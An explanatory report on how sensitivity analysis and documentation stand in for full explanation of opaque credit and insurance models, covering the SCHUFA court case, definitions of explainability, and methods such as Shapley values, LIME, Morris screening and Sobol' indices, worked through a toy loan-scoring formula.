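# Sensitivity analysis and documentation as substitutes for full explanation of opaque AI models in regulated decisions

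## Opaque models and the questions a regulated decision must answer

Banks, insurers and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs or which patient needs attention first. Some of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how the inputs produce the output, either because the process is too complex or because the model's owner withholds the details. Firms must still account for the decisions they make with such models, and they and their supervisors rely largely on sensitivity analysis and documentation as substitutes for a full explanation. Sensitivity analysis measures how a model's output changes when its inputs or settings change. Documentation records how developers built the model and how it has performed since. Both produce useful evidence about a model, but it is much less clear that they can establish the reasons behind a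 single output.

A model here is a calculation that takes facts about a person or case and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. It relies on the assumption that people with similar characteristics will behave similarly. Training data are records of past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether the borrower repaid them. In machine learning, a program searches those records for patterns and sets the model's internal values to fit them, so no programmer writes the rules. A decision threshold is the cut-off that determines what action follows from the number, such as refusing every applicant with an estimated default probability above 5%. The lender chooses the threshold separately from the model, so two lenders can reach opposite decisions from the same number.

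### A refused loan

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) came before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had turned down a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which elements went into the score or how they were weighted. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to order anything more.

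SCHUFA denied having decided anything, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard OQ's appeal, thought this view would leave a gap in the law. As the CJEU summarised the court's reasoning, if only the lender had taken an "automated decision", SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic involved to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have that information.

### Complexity and secrecy

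OQ's difficulty was secrecy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. Other writers make finer distinctions. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, lists the audience's lack of technical training as a separate form of opacity. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that neither secrecy nor the need for expertise is unique to machine learning, since people have long faced decisions made on undisclosed grounds.

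For regulated decisions, the most important distinction is between complexity and secrecy, because they have different remedies. An owner can end secrecy by publishing the model or showing it to a supervisor in confidence, but publication does little for a model that is too complex for anyone to follow.

Selbst and Barocas trace complexity to four mathematical properties. In a linear model, each extra unit of an input moves the output by the same amount. In a monotonic model, the output always moves in one direction as an input rises, though not necessarily at a steady rate. A continuous model has no sudden jumps. Dimensionality is the number of variables. With a linear model of a few variables, a person can predict the result for a new applicant by extending the pattern from known ones. Without those properties, the prediction fails. For example, an extra 1,000 euros of income might lower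 the estimated risk for one applicant and raise it for another with a different mix of debts. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when nobody can run it in their head, even for only some of the inputs.

Whether a person can check a model depends more on how its inputs interact than on how many there are. A model that adds up points for 250 yes-or-no inputs has 250 numbers to check. If a model may treat every combination of answers differently, 12 such inputs allow 4,096 combinations, and 250 allow about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵. Neural networks, which pass inputs through many layers of interacting calculations, are far too complex for anyone to inspect by hand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the 175 billion adjustable values of the language model GPT-3 with an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

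SCHUFA has since given up much of its secrecy by introducing a new score that a person can add up. It describes this score as the sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. The previous method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal, while under the new one a consumer with no payment disruptions automatically receives 264 points. The older scores are still in use. SCHUFA said around 25% of its industry-score customers already used the new score, and it expected about 50% to do so by the end of 2026. It noted that banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch.

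Disclosure did not satisfy everyone. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose ratings had dropped under the new score although their finances had not changed. One called the downgrade neither transparent nor justified. Anyone can now look up how many points a criterion carries, but the table of points does not include the reasons for choosing those values over others.

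Secrecy also keeps firms from fully understanding the models they buy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. A bank that buys access to a supplier's large neural network faces both kinds of opacity, and disclosure by the supplier would remove only the secrecy.

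### What it means to explain a model

*Managing explanations* was published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, but represents only its authors' views. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can explain a model's output, and interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings. In this usage, explainability concerns why a model produced an output, and interpretability concerns how. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses the terms in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, where explainability concerns how and interpretability concerns why. A firm's promise of "explainability" to its supervisor is therefore ambiguous unless the firm says which definition it is using.

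Under the BIS institute's definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but the reverse does not hold. A decision tree, which sorts applicants through a chain of if-then rules, is interpretable because a person can trace the branch an application took. Nobody can trace a deep neural network's decisions this way, but people can still describe much of its behaviour. Explainability also comes in degrees, so a supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". A model has limited explainability when people can explain its outputs only in part.

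When analysts cannot understand a model by inspecting it, they can probe it after it is built to produce a post hoc explanation. In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) did this for a model that predicts mortgage defaults. They changed the inputs and measured how much each one influenced the output, without looking at the model's inner workings.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, whereas a local explanation accounts for one particular output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two refused borrowers, one with a poor payment history and one with too little income. A global explanation that ranks payment history as the most important factor across all applicants may be accurate and still give the wrong reason for refusing the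 borrower with too little income. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while customers mostly want local ones. Jung and Bracke (2019) add that a bank manager or regulator may want to understand a model's underlying mechanics as well as the key drivers of a decision.

### Five questions

How much explanation is enough may depend on how the model is used and who is asking, as FCA and Bank of England staff wrote in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*. Five questions cover most of what people ask about a model in a regulated decision.

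1. Does the model work? Developers ask this while they build it, and validators, who check the model independently of the developers, ask it again before and during use. They answer it by comparing predictions with what later happened.

2. Within what limits does it work? Validators and supervisors need to know for which people, products and economic conditions the results hold. Users need to know too. Rudin describes COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks it possible that many judges do not know this.

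3. Is its use lawful? Supervisors and courts ask whether a firm relied on forbidden factors or treated protected groups worse. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, recall the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than comparable men although gender was not an explicit input.

4. Why did the developers build it this way? Supervisors ask this of firms, and an applicant who objects to the rules themselves is asking it as well. Selbst and Barocas argue that the answer lies in the process of development, including the options that developers considered and dropped. Those options leave no trace in the finished model, so someone has to have written them down.

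5. Why did it give this output to this person? Applicants ask this, and so do the courts that hear their complaints. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a blog about European consumer law, describes a customer whom a mobile operator refused a contract of 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment, even though her credit score was good.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues separate three questions about a model's output for one person: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. For example, a loan applicant may learn that income was the main factor and still not know whether a higher income would have secured the loan.

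### Evidence in place of a full account

Supervisors can accept substitutes for full explanation because several of these questions can be answered without tracing how the model produces its output. Testers can count how often its predictions came true and look for its limits by running it on unusual cases and under changed conditions. Developers' records can show why they chose or rejected particular data. US bank guidance from 2011 told banks that they might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when a supplier does not disclose how a model works.

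Evidence about a model's behaviour can reveal discrimination better than a view of its mechanism can. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some subtle forms appear only in aggregate, when an analyst compares approvals across groups with other factors held equal. Someone who read every rule in the model might find none of them objectionable.

The substitutes have weak points on these questions too. NIST warns that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, and to keep checking as the system changes. The model's limits are particularly hard to establish. A validator can work out how a simple linear model will treat an applicant unlike any in the test data, but with an inscrutable model must first think of that case and then run it. Lawfulness can also depend on individual outputs, because a lender that must by law give an applicant reasons cannot show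 that its use of the model is lawful without saying something about that applicant's output.

Bank supervisors once took a stricter line. In January 2001, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, consulted on letting banks use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold. The Committee warned, as quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that "a 'black box' that is not well understood by bank personnel" provides no confidence in the rating process or in the estimated probabilities of default. It also wanted banks to store long histories of ratings and defaults and to validate their estimates, so it treated records and testing as supplements to understanding the model. However, it acknowledged that checks on default estimates had less statistical power than checks on market-risk models because banks had fewer observations.

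Some regulators still take the strict line. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells firms to treat a third-party model that they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues instead suggest that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models, and if the firm adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to halt the model quickly. Rudin doubts that firms often have to choose between explainability and performance, because simple models tend to do about as well on structured data with meaningful variables. She gives the example of COMPAS, which she says predicts no better than three rules about age and past crimes.

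It is disputed whether sensitivity analysis and documentation can answer an applicant who asks about her own refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that good overall performance cannot settle blame or innocence in a particular decision, so they rely on probing the model instead. If the legal question is whether race affected a loan decision, an analyst can change only the race in the application, run the model again and compare the outcomes. In their view, a difference in outcomes is all the explanation the law needs, and an analyst can obtain it without anyone revealing the model's contents.

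Rudin objects that post hoc explanations are not faithful to the model. Many of them are simpler models that imitate the opaque one, and if the imitation were perfect, the firm could discard the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of those cases. An imitation can also match the original's outputs while relying on different inputs. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in US data, a simple model could predict arrests from race and closely match an original that never uses race. Eight years later, Cickovic and Serafino found that tools that attribute a prediction to individual inputs still depend on strict assumptions about the data that rarely hold.

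These criticisms do not apply equally to every kind of probing. When an analyst changes one input and reruns the actual model, the new output comes from that model rather than an imitation of it. The analyst still has to choose which input to change and by how much, and a different choice can give the same applicant a different answer.

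## Changing the inputs of a single case

A score with only two inputs is enough to show how much depends on the analyst's choices. Suppose a lender scores applicants for risk, with higher scores meaning higher risk. U is card utilisation, the share of her credit limit that an applicant is using, and M is the number of payments she has missed. The model is:

Score = 10 + 30U + 12M, plus 20 if U is above 0.8 and M is at least 1

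The lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant who uses 90% of her limit and has missed two payments scores 10 + 27 + 24 + 20 = 81, so the lender turns her down. Because this formula is open, a reader can check each method's answer against it. With an opaque model, the analyst would have only the scores.

### One input at a time

The simplest method is to change one of the applicant's inputs and leave the rest alone. This deliberate change is called a perturbation. The analyst first writes down the applicant's input values and the version of the model that scored her. The analyst then changes one input, reruns the model and records the difference between the two scores.

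The new value can differ from the old one by a fixed amount, such as five percentage points of utilisation, or it can come from a reference case, a set of input values that the analyst compares with the applicant's. The reference case here is a borrower with U = 0.3 and M = 0, who scores 19. The applicant's score differs from that by 62 points.

Resetting U to 0.3 and leaving M at 2 lowers the applicant's score by 38 points, to 43. Resetting M to 0 and leaving U at 0.9 lowers it by 44 points, to 37. Either change alone would have got her the loan. However, the two drops sum to 82, 20 more than the whole gap. The model adds its 20-point surcharge only when both conditions hold, so each reset removes the surcharge, and adding the two drops counts it twice.

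Starting from the reference case gives the opposite error. Raising U to 0.9 adds 18 points and raising M to 2 adds 24, for a total of 42, because neither change alone triggers the surcharge. All four numbers are correct measurements of the model. The first pair measures what the applicant would gain by removing one problem, and the second measures what the reference borrower would lose by acquiring one. The pairs differ because the effect of each input depends on the other.

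### The size of the step

When the analyst moves an input by a fixed step, the resulting change in output is called a finite difference. Dividing it by the step gives a slope, which makes steps of different sizes comparable. If f is the model, x₁ to xₙ are the applicant's inputs and h is the step in input i, then:

Slope = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)] / h

The calculation takes a case, an input and a step, and returns one number. For the applicant, lowering U by 0.05 takes 1.5 points off the score, or 0.3 points for each percentage point of utilisation. Lowering U by 0.11 takes off 23.3 points, or about 2.1 for each percentage point. Only the second step crosses the threshold at 0.8.

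An analyst who tried only the smaller step would conclude that paying down the card hardly matters, while one who tried only the larger step would see a strong effect but might assume it builds up gradually. Neither step changes the decision, because even the larger one leaves her at 57.7. With two missed payments on her record, she would have to bring utilisation below about 53% to get the loan.

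No step size is right for every model. Small steps accurately show how the model behaves near the applicant's actual values, but they can stop just short of a threshold where the output jumps. Large steps are more likely to cross a threshold, but the change they measure combines the jump with the gradual change on either side of it.

The analyst can avoid picking a single step by running one input through its whole range while holding the others at the applicant's values. This gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows the output at every value of that input. The applicant's curve for utilisation rises steadily from 34 points at U = 0 to 58 at U = 0.8, jumps by 20, and ends at 84. For a person with no missed payments, the curve is a straight line from 10 to 40.

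Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that these plots, which they credit to a 2015 paper by Goldstein and colleagues, can reveal interactions that an average over many people would hide. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have missed no payments and the other half have missed two. The average curve then jumps by 10 points at U = 0.8, although no individual applicant's score jumps by 10. An ICE curve still varies only one input, so analysts need the methods of the next section to see how a model behaves when all its inputs change together.

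### Dividing up the gap

People who ask why a score is high often want an attribution, a number for each input's share of the score. One-at-a-time effects make poor attributions because, as the surcharge shows, they may not add up to the gap. Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to it. A Shapley value is an input's average effect over every order in which the analyst could change the inputs.

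With two inputs there are two orders, both starting from the reference case at 19:

| Order of changes | Effect of U | Effect of M | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U first, then M | 18 | 44 | 62 |
| M first, then U | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28 | 34 | 62 |

Whichever input changes second triggers the surcharge and gets all 20 points, so averaging gives 10 points to each. The general formula for input i is:

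φᵢ = Σ { |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! } × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S is a group of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is its size. f(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and all others take their reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the sum covers every possible S. The calculation uses the model, the case and the reference case, and returns one number per input. For n inputs, it needs the model's output for 2ⁿ combinations, which is 4 for two inputs and more than a million for twenty, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

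Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced a widely used version called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They also proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. Local accuracy means that the shares and the starting value add up to the model's actual output. Missingness means that an input marked as absent gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that input's share does not fall.

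The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an improvised division of the gap. But it applies only once the analyst has decided what to substitute for an absent input, and a different choice produces different shares. The proof also does not show that the lender's model splits the surcharge equally. The model's formula adds the 20 points for the combination of high utilisation and missed payments, without assigning half to each.

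### Choosing the reference case

The same applicant gets very different Shapley values depending on whom the analyst compares her with. The lender would approve all three of these reference borrowers:

| Reference case | Its score | Share of U | Share of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0.3, M = 0 | 19 | 28 | 34 |
| U = 0.3, M = 1 | 31 | 38 | 12 |
| U = 0.85, M = 0 | 35.5 | 1.5 | 44 |

The second borrower has missed a payment and avoids the surcharge only because utilisation is low, so all 20 points go to U. The third borrower is above the utilisation threshold but has missed no payments, so the 20 points go to M. Although the model and the applicant are the same in all three rows, missed payments are the main factor in the first, utilisation is the main factor in the second, and utilisation has almost no effect in the third.

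Using an average does not remove the choice of starting value. In SHAP, the starting value is the model's average output over a population. Because this is demanding to calculate, Lundberg and Lee list simplifying assumptions, the strongest of which replaces the population with one person who has the average value of every input. This shortcut is exact for a linear model with independent inputs, but the surcharge makes the lender's model non-linear.

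Suppose the population consists of two people, the original reference borrower and someone identical to the applicant. Their average score is 50, but a person with their average inputs, U = 0.6 and M = 1, scores only 40. The applicant's Shapley values measured against that average person are 29 for utilisation and 12 for missed payments. Averaging the values measured against each of the two people instead gives 14 for utilisation and 17 for missed payments, which makes missed payments the larger factor.

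Explanations for customers can omit the comparison. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which an insurer tells a driver that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Similarly, the lender could compare its applicant with the first reference borrower and tell her that utilisation accounted for 45% of her result, or compare her with the second and tell her 76%. She could not tell from either percentage which borrower the lender had used.

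An attribution is of little use to a reviewer unless the firm has recorded the applicant's inputs, the model version, the step size, and the reference case with its reasons for choosing it. With those details, another analyst can repeat the calculation and try a different comparison. It also matters when the firm chose the reference case, because a firm that has already seen the results can choose the one that gives the explanation it prefers.

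### Fitting a simpler model around the case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one only for inputs close to those of a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure, which needs no access to the opaque model's inner workings. The analyst supplies the model, the case, the number of samples to draw, a rule for weighting them and a limit on how many inputs the explanation may include.

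The program then makes altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off at random. It runs the opaque model on every copy and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises:

Σ w(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]², where w(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the original case, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. LIME returns the coefficients of g, one for each input in the explanation.

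For the refused applicant, switching an input off can mean setting it to its value in the original reference case. There are then only four possible copies, with scores of 81, 43, 37 and 19, so the analyst can use each of them once instead of sampling. If a copy's weight is divided by four for each input switched off, the best-fitting formula gives utilisation 34 points and missed payments 40. With equal weights, it gives 28 and 34, the same as the Shapley values. As the neighbourhood narrows and the altered copies count for less, the results approach 38 and 44, the one-at-a-time effects. The neighbourhood's width is another setting that changes the answer, so it belongs in the record.

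The surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches the model, also depends on the width. With quarter weights, it gives the applicant 80.2 points, close to her real score of 81, but it gives the reference borrower 6.2 instead of 19. With equal weights, it misses the applicant's score by 5 points. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, can violate local accuracy and consistency. They derived weights that make the same kind of fit return Shapley values. In this example, those values are 28 and 34, and the fit reproduces the score of 81 exactly.

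Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A reviewer could at least use that figure to spot a bad imitation, although a good fit doesn't show how well the formula matches the model on copies that the program never drew.

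LIME has helped find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out test messages right. The explanation for one message showed the classifier relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A rough explanation was enough to expose this fault because any weight on "Posting" was suspicious. A refused borrower needs more precision, since utilisation and missed payments are both plausible reasons and she wants to know how much each counted.

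### What firms use

Shapley values are common in British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), its survey with the FCA, drew responses from 118 firms. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation. The most popular was feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

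These are percentages of firms, not decisions, so a firm that calculated Shapley values once while building a model counts the same as one that calculates them for every refused customer. The survey's figures also don't show whether firms using the same method choose comparable reference cases, and their attributions are comparable only if they do.

More recent figures suggest that firms increasingly depend on models they did not build. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) covers the fourth survey in the series, published in October with responses from 196 firms. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The regulators warned that differences between the surveys limit comparisons. Limited transparency constrained 34% of respondents in adopting outside systems.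 To test a bought-in model by changing its inputs, a firm needs the supplier to let it submit as many altered cases as the method requires.

### Similar cases, different explanations

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that two people with nearly the same inputs and score often would not get nearly the same explanation, as they would expect to. The study applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers trained on the same artificial data. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. LIME and SHAP also often disagreed with each other.

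They measured this by dividing the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two cases, and taking the largest ratio they could find near a given case. A high ratio means that a tiny change in the inputs can produce a very different explanation. They estimated the ratio for models trained on standard datasets and for an image classifier for handwritten digits. Explanation methods that perturb the inputs were generally less stable than methods that use the model's internal gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to each input. A firm that rents a model from a secretive supplier normally cannot obtain those gradients.

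Some instability in explanations accurately reflects the model. Suppose two applicants to the example lender have both missed two payments, but one has a utilisation of 0.79 and the other 0.81. Against the original reference borrower, the first has Shapley values of 14.7 for utilisation and 24 for missed payments, and the second has 25.3 and 34. The ratio for this pair is about 730, compared with 30 for a pair at 0.77 and 0.79. The scores at 0.79 and 0.81 differ by more than 20 points because the surcharge applies to only one of the two applicants, so a faithful explanation has to change as well.

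It is more troubling when the explanation changes but the output does not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that most of the difference was invisible. A neural network assigned it to the same breed with almost the same probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308), but the explanation was remarkably different. The explanation came from a gradient method, which uses the model's internals, so access to them does not solve the problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left open how stable an explanation should be when the model itself is unstable. They thought it reasonable to include unstable influences when tracing an output back to its inputs, but they wanted explanations meant to help people understand the underlying phenomenon to concentrate on what the model uses consistently.

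LIME can also give different explanations for exactly the same case because it relies on random sampling. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant samples little weight. But *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies the random draw as the major source of instability between repeated runs, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because each call generates a new set of samples. Sampling variation can also affect SHAP, as can correlations between inputs, which are covered in the later discussion of causes.

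A firm can make a LIME run repeatable by saving the random seed, the number that determines which samples the program draws. Saving the seed does not make the explanation more accurate, because another seed might have ranked the inputs differently. Running the method with many seeds shows whether the ranking holds. A firm can also use existing training cases instead of random samples, but *OptiLIME* warns that this can approximate the model badly where there are few such cases. An applicant with an unusual financial history could easily have few similar cases in the training data.

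Larger perturbations also make explanations steadier, but the explanations then describe a broad neighbourhood rather than the applicant's exact position. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on how fast the explanations from a variant of LIME can change from one case to the next. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest slope and inversely proportional to the spread of the perturbations, so halving the spread doubles the limit. It is not useful for the example lender's model, because the score jumps at U = 0.8 and the slope there is infinite.

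Stability is a poor measure of an explanation's accuracy. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares three explanation methods, SHAP, LPI and LIME, on logistic regression and naive Bayes, simple models whose workings can be used to check the explanations. SHAP was the most stable by the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, but LPI did better on two other measures of stability. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three, yet its explanations were the most accurate.

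## Varying many inputs across their whole range

A bank choosing a model needs to know what drives its scores across all the applicants it is likely to see. Global sensitivity analysis examines this by varying many inputs together across their whole ranges. The methods in the previous section are local because they start from one person's inputs.

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position Paper* that methods for interpreting machine learning models are a form of sensitivity analysis, which engineers and environmental scientists have applied to their own complex models for decades. The two fields evolved largely separately and sometimes developed the same method independently.

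### How little a one-at-a-time test covers

The way to test whole ranges with the least computation is to start from a typical case and move each input in turn to its lowest and highest values, while keeping the others at their typical values. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how few of the possible combinations of input values this explores. If all ranges have the same length, two inputs form a square and three form a cube. Every test point then lies within the largest circle or sphere that fits inside. The circle fills 78.5% of the square and the sphere 52.4% of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent share is about 0.25%.

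Even these percentages overstate the test's coverage, because the test points lie only along a cross inside the sphere. The test never reaches the corners, where several inputs take unusual values together. The example lender's surcharge applies in such a corner, so neither single change to the first reference borrower triggered it.

The geometric argument gives every combination of inputs equal weight, even though some corners of the input space may contain no real applicants. One-at-a-time testing is adequate for a linear model, where each input has the same effect everywhere, but a validator who cannot see inside a model has no grounds for assuming it is linear.

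### Screening a long list of inputs

Morris screening, which dates from 1991, keeps the simplicity of changing one input at a time but repeats the exercise from many different starting points. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide each input's range into a few levels and pick a random starting point.
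2. Run the model, change one input by a fixed step and run it again. The slope between the two runs is that input's elementary effect.
3. From the new point, change another input, and continue in random order until every input has changed once. This path is a trajectory.
4. Repeat from other starting points, typically for 10 to 50 trajectories.

With k inputs, each trajectory takes k + 1 runs, so r trajectories take r(k + 1). Ten trajectories for a model with 200 inputs take 2,010 runs.

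The analyst then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each input's elementary effects. A large standard deviation shows that the effect depends on where the analyst measures it, either because it is non-linear or because the input interacts with others. Campolongo and colleagues added a third measure, the mean of the absolute effects, because positive and negative effects can cancel out in the ordinary mean and make an important input seem unimportant.

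A small model shows the problem:

Y = X₁ + X₂ × X₃

The three inputs are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising X₁ by one always raises Y by one. Raising X₂ by one changes Y by the value of X₃, which is negative as often as positive. At randomly drawn points, the mean effect of X₂ is therefore about 0, but its mean absolute effect is about 0.8.

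Analysts need fewer model runs if they vary whole groups of inputs at once, but then they can't tell which inputs in a group matter. Campolongo and colleagues tested this approach on a function with nine inputs, divided into three groups that each mixed strong and weak inputs. With ten trajectories, the method correctly found that the groups were about equally important, but it ranked two of them in the wrong order. Screening is better for finding inputs to set aside than for ranking the rest.

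### Dividing up the variance

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', give each input a share of the output's variance, which measures how widely the outputs spread around their average. When the inputs are independent, the variance splits into separate parts:

V(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

Vᵢ is the part that input i produces alone, Vᵢⱼ is the extra part from the interaction of inputs i and j, and so on up to the interaction of all k inputs. Analysts usually report two indices for each input:

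First-order index: Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

Total index: Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "with these inputs held fixed". For the first-order index, the analyst fixes Xᵢ, averages the output over all the other inputs, and measures how much that average varies as Xᵢ changes. For the total index, the analyst fixes every other input and measures how much the output still varies. The total index therefore includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ.

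In the small model, X₁ and the product X₂ × X₃ each have variance 1, so V(Y) is 2. The average output moves one for one with X₁, which gives X₁ a first-order index of 1/2. Fixing X₂ at any value leaves the average output at 0, because X₃ averages 0, so the first-order index of X₂ is 0. The same is true of X₃. With X₁ and X₃ fixed, the remaining variance is X₃², which averages 1, so the total index of X₂ is 1/2. By the same reasoning, X₁ and X₃ also have total indices of 1/2.

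A report that gave only first-order indices would make X₂ and X₃ look irrelevant, although together they produce half the variance. An alert reader could notice the omission because the first-order indices add up to 0.5, whereas they would add up to 1 in a model without interactions. The total indices add up to 1.5 because those for X₂ and X₃ both include the same interaction.

Analysts usually estimate both indices by drawing two tables, A and B, each with N random cases, and running the model on all of them. For each input, the analyst copies table A, replaces that input's column with the one from B, and runs the model on the altered copy. The input's total index is half the average squared difference between the outputs for A and for the altered copy, divided by the variance of the model's output.

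This design takes N(k + 2) runs for k inputs, so 200 inputs with N = 1,000 take 202,000 runs. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) used Morris screening for its complex model of blood flow because of the number of runs this design takes. Measuring every interaction separately takes 2ᵏ × N runs, according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), or more than a billion for 20 inputs at the same N.

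Scholbeck and colleagues describe a common practice of first screening inputs with few model runs, then calculating Sobol' indices only for the inputs that remain. If Morris screening reduced 200 inputs to 15, the two stages together would take 19,010 runs. Screening with few runs can discard an input that matters only in a region those runs did not sample.

### Working from an imitation or from old records

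Another way to reduce the number of model runs is to train a surrogate on a modest number of the model's outputs and analyse the surrogate instead. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) develops a surrogate for this purpose, and *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) uses one to calculate Sobol' indices for image classifiers. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that the surrogate adds its own uncertainty, and Rudin's objection to imitations also applies.

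A bank that has a supplier's past scores but cannot rerun the model has fewer options. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) proposes fitting a machine learning model to such records and estimating first-order indices from it. A second index measures how much predictions depend on having a given input available, across different combinations of the others, which should help with inputs like X₂ and X₃ that matter only together. Past records cannot show how the supplier's model would treat a kind of applicant who has never applied.

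### Shuffling inputs and drawing curves

To calculate an input's permutation importance, the analyst measures the model's prediction error on cases with known outcomes, shuffles that input's values among those cases, and measures the error again. The importance is the increase in error. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trace the method to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman on random forests, which are models made of many decision trees.

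If a model predicts Y in the small example perfectly, shuffling any one of the three inputs raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, so this method does detect X₂ and X₃. With independent inputs and squared error, the increase for such a model is always twice the variance that the total Sobol' index counts for that input.

One model may rely heavily on an input that an equally accurate model barely uses. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) illustrates this with several classifiers that all fit the same 300 simulated data points well, though some rely on a given input much more than others. If a lender's model barely uses income, a validator therefore cannot conclude that income is irrelevant to default.

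An importance score also doesn't show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output, so analysts draw curves as well. To make a partial dependence plot, they pick an input and a list of values for it. They set the input to the first value in every case in the data, run the model on all the cases and average the outputs, then do the same for each remaining value. The resulting curve is the average of the ICE curves from the previous section.

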